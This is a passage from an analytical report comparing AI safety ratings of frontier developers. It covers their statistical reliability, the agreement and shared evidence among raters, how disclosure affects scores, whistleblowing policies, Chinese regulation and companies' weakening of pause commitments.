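Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is about 1.5 times that error. If the two companies deserved the same score, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in seven. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is about the same size as the error, so it could easily be chance. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is 2.7 times the error, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Anthropic's lead over xAI is almost eight times the error.

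Five reviewers per domain is a reasonable guess for Winter 2025, but probably too many for Summer 2025. Only certain averages are possible with a given number of reviewers, so the number can be estimated from the decimals in the published scores. It was probably between three and six in Winter 2025, depending on the domain, but only two or three in Summer 2025. With two reviewers per domain, the error of a gap rises to about 0.41, which makes Anthropic's lead of 0.54 over OpenAI in Summer 2025 much less convincing.

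Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, and some kinds of dependence make the gaps more reliable. For example, a reviewer who is strict with every company barely affects the gaps. If the correlation between a reviewer's errors on Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.5, the error of the gap between the two companies would fall from 0.26 to 0.18.

Other kinds of dependence make the gaps less reliable. A reviewer who trusts Anthropic may give it higher grades in every domain, so averaging the domains does little to cancel the error. In an extreme case, the same five reviewers would grade all six domains, and each would apply one fixed opinion of a company throughout. The error in a gap would then be 0.63, which is larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

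The changes between editions offer a rough check on these figures. Even with no real changes, an error of 0.18 per score would move companies' scores by an average of about 0.21 points between editions. The actual average was 0.26 in Winter 2025 and 0.22 in Summer 2026, so this error could account for most of the typical movement.

But none of the top three companies' scores moved by more than 0.07 points in the latest edition. Under these assumptions, noise of that size would produce such small changes only about one time in a hundred. Either reviewers agree more closely about the leading companies than the estimate assumes, or they tend to repeat the grades they gave last time.

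Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has averaged 0.52 points across the four editions. If the editions were independent tests, the error in that average would be about 0.13, and luck would be a very poor explanation for the lead. But they are not independent, because the same four reviewers sat on every panel. A few odd grades are unlikely to have put Anthropic first four times in a row, but the panel could have a lasting preference for the way Anthropic works.

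## Do the raters agree, and are they independent of one another?

Ratings by other people might reveal whether the AI Safety Index's panel has a lasting preference for the way Anthropic works, but further editions from the same reviewers won't. In mid-2025, the only time all three ratings were current, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first. They agreed with the panel on most of the order below Anthropic, but not on Google DeepMind. In July 2025, SaferAI put Google DeepMind just behind Meta, while the panel put it well ahead of Meta.

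### The order in mid-2025

The next table ranks the five companies that all three ratings cover. The figure in brackets is each company's score, rescaled so that the lowest of the five is 0 and the highest is 100.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) |
| OpenAI | 2 (66) | 2 (88) | 3 (58) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (44) | 4 (12) | 2 (75) |
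| xAI | 4 (11) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Meta | 5 (0) | 3 (24) | 4 (8) |

The three raters agreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs among the five companies. All three put Anthropic above each of the others, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagreed about the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Meta and xAI.

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. With five companies, the calculation is short:

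1. Take the difference between each company's two ranks and square it.
2. Add up the squares.
3. Divide the sum by 20 and subtract the result from 1.

For example, the ranks of Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place between the index and SaferAI, and Meta's differs by two. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 - 6/20, or 0.7.

| Raters | Sum of squares | Rank correlation | Chance that two random orders would agree at least this well |
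|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 6 | 0.7 | 1 in 9 |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.8 | 1 in 15 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.7 | 1 in 9 |

These correlations look high, but five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, so fairly similar orders often come up by luck. None of the three pairs of raters meets the usual statistical standard, which is a less than 1 in 20 chance of agreement at least that close arising by luck. The three orders together do meet it, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall agreement, although the raters might agree because they share a mistake.

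The correlations also depend on small differences in score. SaferAI had Meta only two percentage points above Google DeepMind. If their order had been reversed, SaferAI's correlation with each of the other ratings would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9. In the index, xAI was only 0.17 points above Meta, and swapping them would have raised the index's correlations to 0.9 as well. The panel did put Meta above xAI in Summer 2026, which settled one of the three disputed pairs.

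The ranks don't show how much the raters differed about Google DeepMind. Its score was three quarters of the way from xAI's to Anthropic's on AI Lab Watch, but only about an eighth of the way in SaferAI's ratings. AI Lab Watch's scores therefore suggest that the field would be in much safer hands with Google DeepMind than with xAI, while SaferAI's suggest it would hardly be safer.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind changed places

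Investors have a similar problem with sustainability ratings, which score companies on their environmental and social records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope is about which topics a rater includes. One agency might count lobbying while another ignores it.
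- Measurement is about how a rater judges a topic. One agency might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- Weight is about how much each topic counts towards the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Part of the measurement problem was that an agency's general opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company on particular topics. A panel that trusted Anthropic could make the same error.

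The AI safety ratings agree better than that. The correlation between their scores, rather than their ranks, averages 0.82 in mid-2025. But this covers only five companies, including some obvious leaders and laggards, while Berg and his colleagues studied hundreds. Five companies are also too few for a statistical breakdown of the disagreement, though simple arithmetic can break down much of it for a single pair.

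In the Summer 2025 edition, Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.70 points in the panel's scores. The next table shows how the Future of Life Institute's domain scores produced that lead.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Current harms | 2.50 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
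| Governance | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Information sharing | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

None of Google DeepMind's lead came from safety frameworks, the only domain in which the panel was grading the same thing as SaferAI.

About half of the lead came from risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. These domains include dangerous-capability test results, benchmark scores and published research, which SaferAI leaves out, so this part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the ratings cover. Google DeepMind had published numerical results from its biological and cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for such dangers but gave few details and no figures. The panel could reward Google DeepMind for publishing its results, but SaferAI's method gave it no credit for them.

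Scope also explains most of the gap on AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind scored 16 points higher than Meta. More than two thirds of that lead came from risk assessment and safety research.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that both July reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". The objection is stronger against SaferAI, which looked at a single document, than against the index.

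SaferAI's earlier ratings are consistent with this explanation. Semafor reports that in October 2024, before SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score. Meta's score at the time was 14%. But Meta published its first framework before the July 2025 round, so the change in scope can't fully explain the reversal.

Nearly all the rest of Google DeepMind's lead in the index came from information sharing. SaferAI also scores transparency, but by what a company's framework promises to report. It gave Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to the Future of Life Institute. The index's reviewers looked at what the companies had done. They marked Meta down because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks, and noted that Meta and xAI were the only companies based in G7 countries that had not filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers.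 Transparency makes up a little over 1% of SaferAI's total, while information sharing makes up a sixth of the index, so this disagreement barely affected SaferAI's rating but had a large effect on the index.

### Two readings of the same frameworks

The safety frameworks domain is a more direct test because the panel and SaferAI judged the same documents. The panel gave Meta and Google DeepMind 1.5 each. SaferAI's scores at the time were 26% for Meta and 22% for Google DeepMind, and the panel's reviewers had those scores when they made their ratings.

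Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind with SaferAI largely because of risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's scores, lists 69% for Meta and 25% for Google DeepMind on risk modelling. This score counts for a tenth of the total, so the difference added 4.4 points to Meta's lead, more than the entire lead. Stelling and colleagues also fault Google DeepMind for noncommittal wording, such as saying something "may be updated if deemed necessary".

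SaferAI gave Meta another 2.6 points over Google DeepMind for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the scores shows Meta at 90% on that criterion and Google DeepMind at 10%. But the index's reviewers, judging the same policies, concluded that no company had said clearly enough when it would pause. The two raters disagreed about measurement, with SaferAI judging Meta's promise close to the best possible and the panel finding it too vague to rely on.

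The institute attributes the differences between SaferAI's scores and its own to how the panel weighted the dimensions. One reviewer said they had put more weight on risk treatment and governance, because understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than Meta on both of those dimensions, while Meta scored much higher on the other two.

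But different weights alone probably don't explain the tie. On SaferAI's figures, the companies would be level only if treatment and governance made up about 80% of the grade, compared with 50% in SaferAI's own total. A simpler explanation may be that letter grades are too coarse to show the gap. Judging by how the panel graded Anthropic and Google DeepMind, SaferAI's four-point gap would correspond to about 0.2 grade points, less than the step from a D+ to a C-.

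In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. SaferAI's ratings, published that December, still put Meta one point ahead. The two groups of experts had read the same sort of document and come to different conclusions. Stelling and colleagues say that the various assessments "complement rather than contradict each other by measuring different dimensions", which is fair for the overall scores but not for the frameworks.

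Google DeepMind was clearly ahead of Meta on published testing and research in 2025, and two raters agree on that. The evidence doesn't support putting either company first on written promises.

### What the raters borrow from one another

The raters' agreement counts for less because they share material.

For the safety frameworks domain of the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's assessment. Reviewers got SaferAI's scores of 24 June for every criterion, along with a database of the quotations behind them. They were free to disagree, but the grades they gave the five companies correlate at 0.94 with the scores they saw. The frameworks grade therefore can't count as a second opinion, though the correlation doesn't prove that the reviewers copied SaferAI, since two competent readers could easily reach similar results.

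By Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reduced its reliance on SaferAI. The institute says that SaferAI provided its indicators and underlying evidence, while the panel did all the scoring. This makes the panel's judgement more independent of SaferAI's, but the two ratings still share evidence. If SaferAI's staff had overlooked a paragraph in a company's framework, reviewers relying on their evidence could easily have missed it too.

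The index also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research for one of the four indicators in its existential safety domain. In 2026, the institute's staff added papers published since the list's last update and work by companies the list had not covered. SaferAI's December paper also cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 had exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

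One way to see how much this borrowing affects the agreement is to take out the domains that use it. Without safety frameworks and existential safety, the Summer 2025 scores would have been as follows:

| Company | All six domains | Without the two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 3.18 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.13 |

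The order doesn't change, so the index's rank correlations with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch stay at 0.7 and 0.8. The borrowed material did not create the agreement about who is ahead.

The raters also share a funder, belong to the same small community and rely on what companies publish about themselves, and these links are harder to remove. A misleading model card could mislead every rater who reads it. If the raters all overvalue, say, published research on how models might deceive their developers, they will all overrate the companies that publish it, and their agreement will seem to confirm the ratings.

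If three raters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of c, they provide as much information as 3/(1 + 2c) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, that is one and a half independent raters, and with 0.8 it is barely more than one. Nobody knows the correlation for these ratings, and five companies are too few to estimate it. But it is very unlikely to be zero, so Anthropic's three first places are weaker evidence than first places from three independent raters would be.

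Disagreement between linked raters is especially informative. The index's panel and SaferAI share evidence, which should push them towards the same view of a company's framework. They still ended up far apart on Google DeepMind, which suggests that judgements of a framework are noisy even when experts work from the same quotations.

### Cambridge's review of company policies in 2023

A few other comparisons offer a partial check, because they used different criteria.

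The oldest comparison came before all three ratings. In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers. At its request, six companies released their safety policies on the same day. In a rapid review published by a research centre in Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

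| Company | Score | Approximate points out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI were one point apart, the difference between "maybe" and "yes" on one practice. Anthropic led Google DeepMind by six points, equivalent to meeting three more practices in full.

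Much of that lead may have been due to timing. Anthropic was the only company that had already published a safety framework. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost marks mainly because they were still preparing theirs, and both have since published one. Anthropic also lost marks. It apparently thought the government's questions about data covered only user data, so it said little about how it collected and checked the rest of its training data.

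Meta's low score had a more lasting cause. The company did badly on protecting its models from theft and on monitoring misuse, both of which are difficult when anyone can download its models.

In the Cambridge review, the four companies that also appear in the later ratings ranked in the order Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta. They ranked in the same order on AI Lab Watch in 2025, and a random order would match one time in 24. But Stein-Perlman co-wrote the review and was the sole author of AI Lab Watch, which weakens the match as evidence that independent raters agree. The main reason to consider the review independent is that a government chose its criteria.

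### The White House commitments

Anthropic came first in all of these comparisons except *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Starting in July 2023, leading American AI companies made promises to the Biden administration on subjects such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. The study used a rubric based on these promises to score each company on public evidence that it had kept them.

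OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices, and each scored at least 60%. xAI had not made the commitments.

Meta was therefore at most 23 points behind OpenAI and had at least 72% of its score. On AI Lab Watch that summer, Meta had less than a third of OpenAI's score. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the White House promises set a much lower bar than Stein-Perlman's list. Companies look more alike on basic safety practices than on readiness for the most dangerous systems.

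This may also be why OpenAI rather than Anthropic came first. The promises covered more everyday matters than the other ratings do, and less of what Anthropic is known for, such as detailed rules for dangerous models. Measurement may also have affected the result. According to the study, the promises were often so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do to keep them, and the White House had set up no way of monitoring them. Another reasonable reading of the promises might have changed the order at the top. Anthropic's first place in the other ratings depends partly on their using a list of practices that people worried about catastrophic risk would choose.

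### A tracker of how models behave

In all of these comparisons, the raters all rely on company documents. A newer kind of scorecard can avoid this by testing the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

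That fits the low index scores of DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and other companies that release their models in this way. It supports the broad division between the leaders and the rest with evidence that doesn't come from company documents. It can't be used to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against one another, because all three keep their flagship models closed.

Open-weight developers, however, scored higher on average than closed ones in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much companies disclose.

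## Do the ratings measure care or openness?

Outside raters work mostly from what companies publish, so a gap between two scores may come partly from a difference in openness. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing can look the same as one that never tests them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, in its own AI Safety Index, it is hard to tell a poor safety strategy from poor transparency because companies control what they disclose.

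The problem is worse for practices that people outside the company can't directly check. Anyone with access to a model can test how it answers dangerous questions, but outsiders can't watch managers decide whether to release it.

### Precautions that raters can't see

The index doesn't cover how well companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The institute calls this protection critical but says it can't assess it, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. The index instead covers how companies assess the cyber risks of their models. That is a poor substitute, since a company could carefully test whether its model can break into other people's networks while leaving its own network badly defended.

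The institute also accepts that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure from outside. And it can't verify what companies report. Both problems favour companies that publish a lot, because staying silent lowers a careful company's score and exaggerating raises a careless one's.

### How the choice of indicators can widen a gap

The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for its Summer 2025 edition by five criteria. These included "high signal value", meaning that an indicator should reveal real differences in companies' investments and priorities, and enough public evidence to judge the indicator. The 2026 edition kept nearly all of the previous edition's indicators, and the institute again says it focused on areas where it could identify meaningful differences.

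These are sensible rules for a scorecard, but they affect the size of the gaps between companies. Suppose there are ten equally important precautions, and companies A and B take the same six. Of the other four, A takes and publishes three, while B takes two and publishes one.

| Precautions counted | Company A | Company B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, with full knowledge | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
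| Only the four where companies differ, with full knowledge | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Only those four, counting what each company published | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

A is slightly more careful than B but scores three times as high. Half of the final gap between their scores exists because B did not disclose one precaution.

Leaving out precautions that both companies take widens the gap between their scores but can't change their order. Leaving out precautions for lack of evidence can also reverse the order, because the companies may differ on them. If A took only two of the six hidden precautions, it would take five of the ten overall and B would take eight, yet the scorecard would still show A far ahead of the more careful company.

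The real index probably doesn't exaggerate this much. Its reviewers grade companies against a described standard rather than just counting precautions. It also includes some indicators on which every company does badly, such as human uplift trials, and these bring the grades closer together. But nobody can work out how much the selection widens the spread without knowing how companies compare on the precautions the index leaves out. SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in older industries, which makes this kind of selection less of a concern, although it grades only documents.

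### Whistleblowing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Whistleblowing is a useful test because the institute separately assesses whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge quality, the institute's staff score 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards such as the European Union's whistleblowing directive. They give a feature 0 if they have no information about it.

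| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its full policy | Yes | No | No |
| Policy quality, out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Recent public record | Dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned product | Faces several retaliation claims, which it disputes or has not answered | Enforced a ban on disparaging the company |
| Governance grade | C | C- | D+ |

OpenAI is the most open of the three. But according to the Future of Life Institute, it published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports revealed that it had restricted what people could say about the company. A year later, the institute was telling other developers to match OpenAI's transparency. Publishing the policy was an improvement, but it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI had cared about whistleblowers before then.

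Google DeepMind's unpublished policy scores slightly higher than OpenAI's published one. Google DeepMind's policy protects staff who report that the company deceived outside evaluators or regulators (it scores 10 on this, and OpenAI's scores 2). It also protects staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, where OpenAI's scores 0. OpenAI's policy does better on procedure, with a written acknowledgement within seven days and an update within three months.

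The institute knows most of this about Google DeepMind only because the company answered its survey. Without those answers, it would have had little more than Google's public code of conduct. It judged Alibaba Cloud on a public code of ethics and gave it 0.5. The codes may differ, but the comparison suggests that a company could score around 5 or close to 0 for the same internal policy, depending on whether it describes that policy.

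Some of the zeros are hard to take literally. All nine companies score 0 for rules on how long they keep records of whistleblowing reports. Google and Meta have large legal departments, so they probably have such rules but didn't tell the institute about them.

Meta's policy scores 10 for keeping a whistleblower's identity confidential and 10 for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, but 0 for stating that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from raising safety concerns. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, from promoting her memoir or criticising the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The memoir isn't mainly about AI safety, but employees with safety concerns could reasonably take the case as a warning.

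The other two records are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed the executive in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but the company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. One of the claims against Google came from an AI engineer who said it had dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google denies the claim. Another had nothing to do with AI. It came from a British sales employee, whose claims a judge rejected. A company as large as Google will have more employment disputes than a small developer, even if it treats its employees just as well.

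Secrecy alone doesn't explain Meta's poor governance grade, since Meta also has the weakest policy of the three companies and the most clearly documented case of suppressing criticism. OpenAI's slight lead over Google DeepMind, however, could easily come from having published its policy, since the two policies are about equally good and both companies have disputed records.

### Reading a blank record

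The institute found no reports of retaliation at Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek or Mistral. Some of its reviewers saw little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of reported incidents in the companies' favour. All three companies got an F for governance.

A clean record is stronger evidence of good conduct when the public would be likely to hear about a problem. Suppose half of all companies punish staff who raise concerns. If such cases become public eight times out of ten, a clean record lowers the chance that a particular company punishes these staff from 50% to about 17%. If they become public only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47%.

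Zhipu and DeepSeek are probably closer to the second case. The institute says China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, and it cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. DeepSeek's silence may not be entirely its own choice. Zhipu skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's survey, and both companies score 0 on all 29 features of a good policy. Those scores are almost no evidence of how either company treats its staff.

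### Are the Chinese companies' scores too low?

Neither company has published a safety framework, but both must follow binding rules that have no close equivalent in the United States. Chinese developers have to file their algorithms with regulators, complete a security assessment before offering a model to the public, record where their training data came from, and make their models refuse certain requests. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, well above the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. Regulators can also suspend a service or revoke its licence.

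China also requires companies to add a visible or audible label to AI-generated content that could mislead people, and to include hidden data in each file identifying the service that produced it. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable marking of AI-generated text at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute reported that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. It said rules such as those on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

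These facts support the view that the index underrates Zhipu and DeepSeek. Companies score higher on many of its indicators if they write and publish their own rules. As the institute acknowledged in 2025, this practice is far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves when the state already does. A company may be closely supervised by a regulator and still have little to show an outside grader.

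Safety benchmarks offer a partial check, because outsiders can run them without the company's help. The next table compares the two companies with Google DeepMind on the four sets of benchmarks in the 2026 index.

| Benchmark | Google DeepMind | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Refusing requests that break laws or policies (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
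| General trustworthiness (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | 57.7 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

Zhipu does better than Google DeepMind on three of the four benchmarks, and DeepSeek isn't far behind. In the current harms domain, which includes these benchmarks, Zhipu's grade is only 0.3 points below Google DeepMind's. In the other five domains, where graders depend more on what companies disclose, the difference averages 1.6 points. We would expect this pattern if Zhipu's rating were low partly because it discloses little, but also if it trained its models to behave well in ordinary use and neglected most other precautions.

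Chinese regulation covers different dangers, which is the main problem with relying on it. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers, but its detailed testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. A national policy document calls for regular tests for loss of control, but it has no legal force. A company could therefore obey every binding rule without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

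For this reason, the institute calls deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. A Center for AI Safety test of whether models refuse hazardous questions about virology shows why this matters. DeepSeek got the worst possible score, and Zhipu and Google DeepMind were close to it. Google can add filters around a model it runs on its own computers, but Zhipu and DeepSeek release their models for anyone to download, with no safeguards designed to survive tampering.

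The charge of passivity fits DeepSeek better than Zhipu. Zhipu told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk, which it hasn't published. It also said it logs internal use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and monitors for suspicious outputs in real time. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. Nobody outside Zhipu can check the internal measures, and the company still got an F for existential safety.

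Being open about its lack of outside testing didn't help Zhipu much in risk assessment either. It got an F, the same grade as DeepSeek, which didn't answer the survey.

The institute may also be applying a double standard. It attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to regulation but doesn't explicitly treat American companies' ratings the same way, although it notes that American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. If a company deserves less credit for safety measures that the law requires, that should apply in every country.

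There is a reasonable case that the overall scores understate how careful these companies, especially Zhipu, are about ordinary harms. The case is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because neither the regulations nor the benchmarks show that either company takes adequate precautions. Their low scores reflect a lack of evidence that they are careful, rather than evidence that they are careless.

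### A rating of openness alone

If the safety ratings measured only openness, they should rank companies in much the same order as a rating designed to measure openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford CRFM, scores developers on 100 indicators, including facts about training data that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Its December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time.

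The two kinds of rating differ most clearly on Meta. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon in the middle of the field. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to stand out. In the AI Safety Index published the same month, Anthropic was 1.57 points ahead of Meta, more than one and a half letter grades. Differences in general openness can't easily explain a gap that large.

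A company can also be very open without being a leader in safety. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that none of the three safety ratings covers, scored 66 out of 100 for transparency, against an average of about 41.

This comparison doesn't rule out that the safety ratings measure openness about safety in particular. A developer that said a lot about its safety tests and almost nothing about its training data would get a high safety rating and a middling transparency score. Anthropic may be an example, since it publishes detailed test results and a long description of how its models should behave.

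Transparency scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into being rated. Companies that write their own transparency reports and engage with the researchers score considerably higher, much as answering the survey can help a company in the AI Safety Index. AI21 Labs scored only 25 in 2023, and its much higher score in 2025 shows that a company can become far more open on paper within two years. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Stanford CRFM had made several indicators stricter and added new companies, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive developers became.

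### Openness as part of care

There is also a good argument for rewarding openness in its own right. A company can be wrong about how safe its models are, and it is more likely to discover the mistake when outsiders can check its work. For instance, because Meta published its cyber tests, outside researchers could show that the tests had badly understated what its models could do.

Openness can also make it harder for a company to repeat a mistake unnoticed. In 2025, someone made two unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompts. One led the chatbot to censor political content and the other to make racially charged statements. The institute records that xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. Outsiders can now check the prompts for suspicious changes, as long as xAI keeps its promise.

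But some kinds of openness are careless. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous virology task could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a company that publishes its model weights can't take them back. DeepSeek releases both its finished models and intermediate versions from training, which helps safety researchers but gives everyone else the same access. A careful company has to keep some things secret, and raters can't easily distinguish that from secrecy that hides a problem.

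For the argument against pausing, openness matters most when a company asks others to trust it with the lead. A hidden precaution may make the world safer, but it gives governments and rival developers no reason to believe that the company is more careful than its competitors. The hidden precaution still counts as much as a published one when assessing how much risk the company's models pose.

Independent auditors could help with both questions, because they can inspect records that a company has good reason not to publish. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. If auditors get enough access and report honestly, a careful company that publishes little could demonstrate its care without revealing how it protects its models.

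## Do higher-rated companies behave more carefully?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the four highest-rated companies in the AI Safety Index. All four have weakened or dropped a promise to pause, and in 2026 all four had models that broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and Meta do not differ on either point, although their index scores are 1.34 points apart. The ratings fit companies' conduct better in some other cases, such as xAI's handling of a scandal over sexualised images and Anthropic's refusal of a military contract.

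### The retreat from pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute quotes the companies' old and new promises in the grading sheets for its July 2026 edition.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current promise | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind | To delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | February 2026 |
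| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | To "halt further development" at the critical danger level until it has specified safeguards, though it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development", later softened to "may involve" a hold | None | Second half of 2025 |
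| Meta | "Stop" at the critical danger level and "Do not release" at the high level | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | April 2026 |

Anthropic's original promise depended mainly on whether its own safety measures were ready. Its new promise also depends on its rivals, because the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it is well ahead of them. The company reasons that strict measures could be counterproductive if only one developer adopts them.

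Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, quotes Sabina Nong, who led the index's evidence-gathering, as saying that Anthropic will now only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. That condition is different from having a significant lead. According to the grading sheet, Anthropic had the strongest model at the time, so its remaining promise may have applied, but Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

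The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by comparing its own risks with those of its competitors. Anthropic may still use this comparison as part of its justification, but if it plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

OpenAI made its change first and still has the clearest commitment to halt development. It can relax its requirements in response to a rival only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind weakened its wording in steps, from "would" to "may" and then to no promise.

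Meta's old wording, "Stop", was the strictest of the four. In June 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 90% for its policy on halting development, and Meta replaced the policy less than ten months later. The index's panel then raised Meta's grade for safety frameworks from a D+ to a C-, probably because the new document was fuller in other ways.

The panel's reviewers described the industry's changes as a "moving goalpost". They objected that, under all the developers' frameworks, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The panel wanted companies to treat pausing as a red line, whatever their competitors did.

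Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the companies had "all broken promises now". That is slightly too strong, because a company breaks a promise to pause only if its model crosses the stated danger threshold and it carries on anyway. The institute records no case of this among the four companies, which changed their rules instead. But if a company can rewrite its rule whenever it gets close to the threshold, the difference is small for anyone relying on the promise.

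Lower-rated companies had less to retreat from. Mistral, which came last in the index, signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below set thresholds. But Mistral has published no thresholds of its own, so it is unclear what would require it to stop.

### Holding back at a cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence for its high rating. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, it demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

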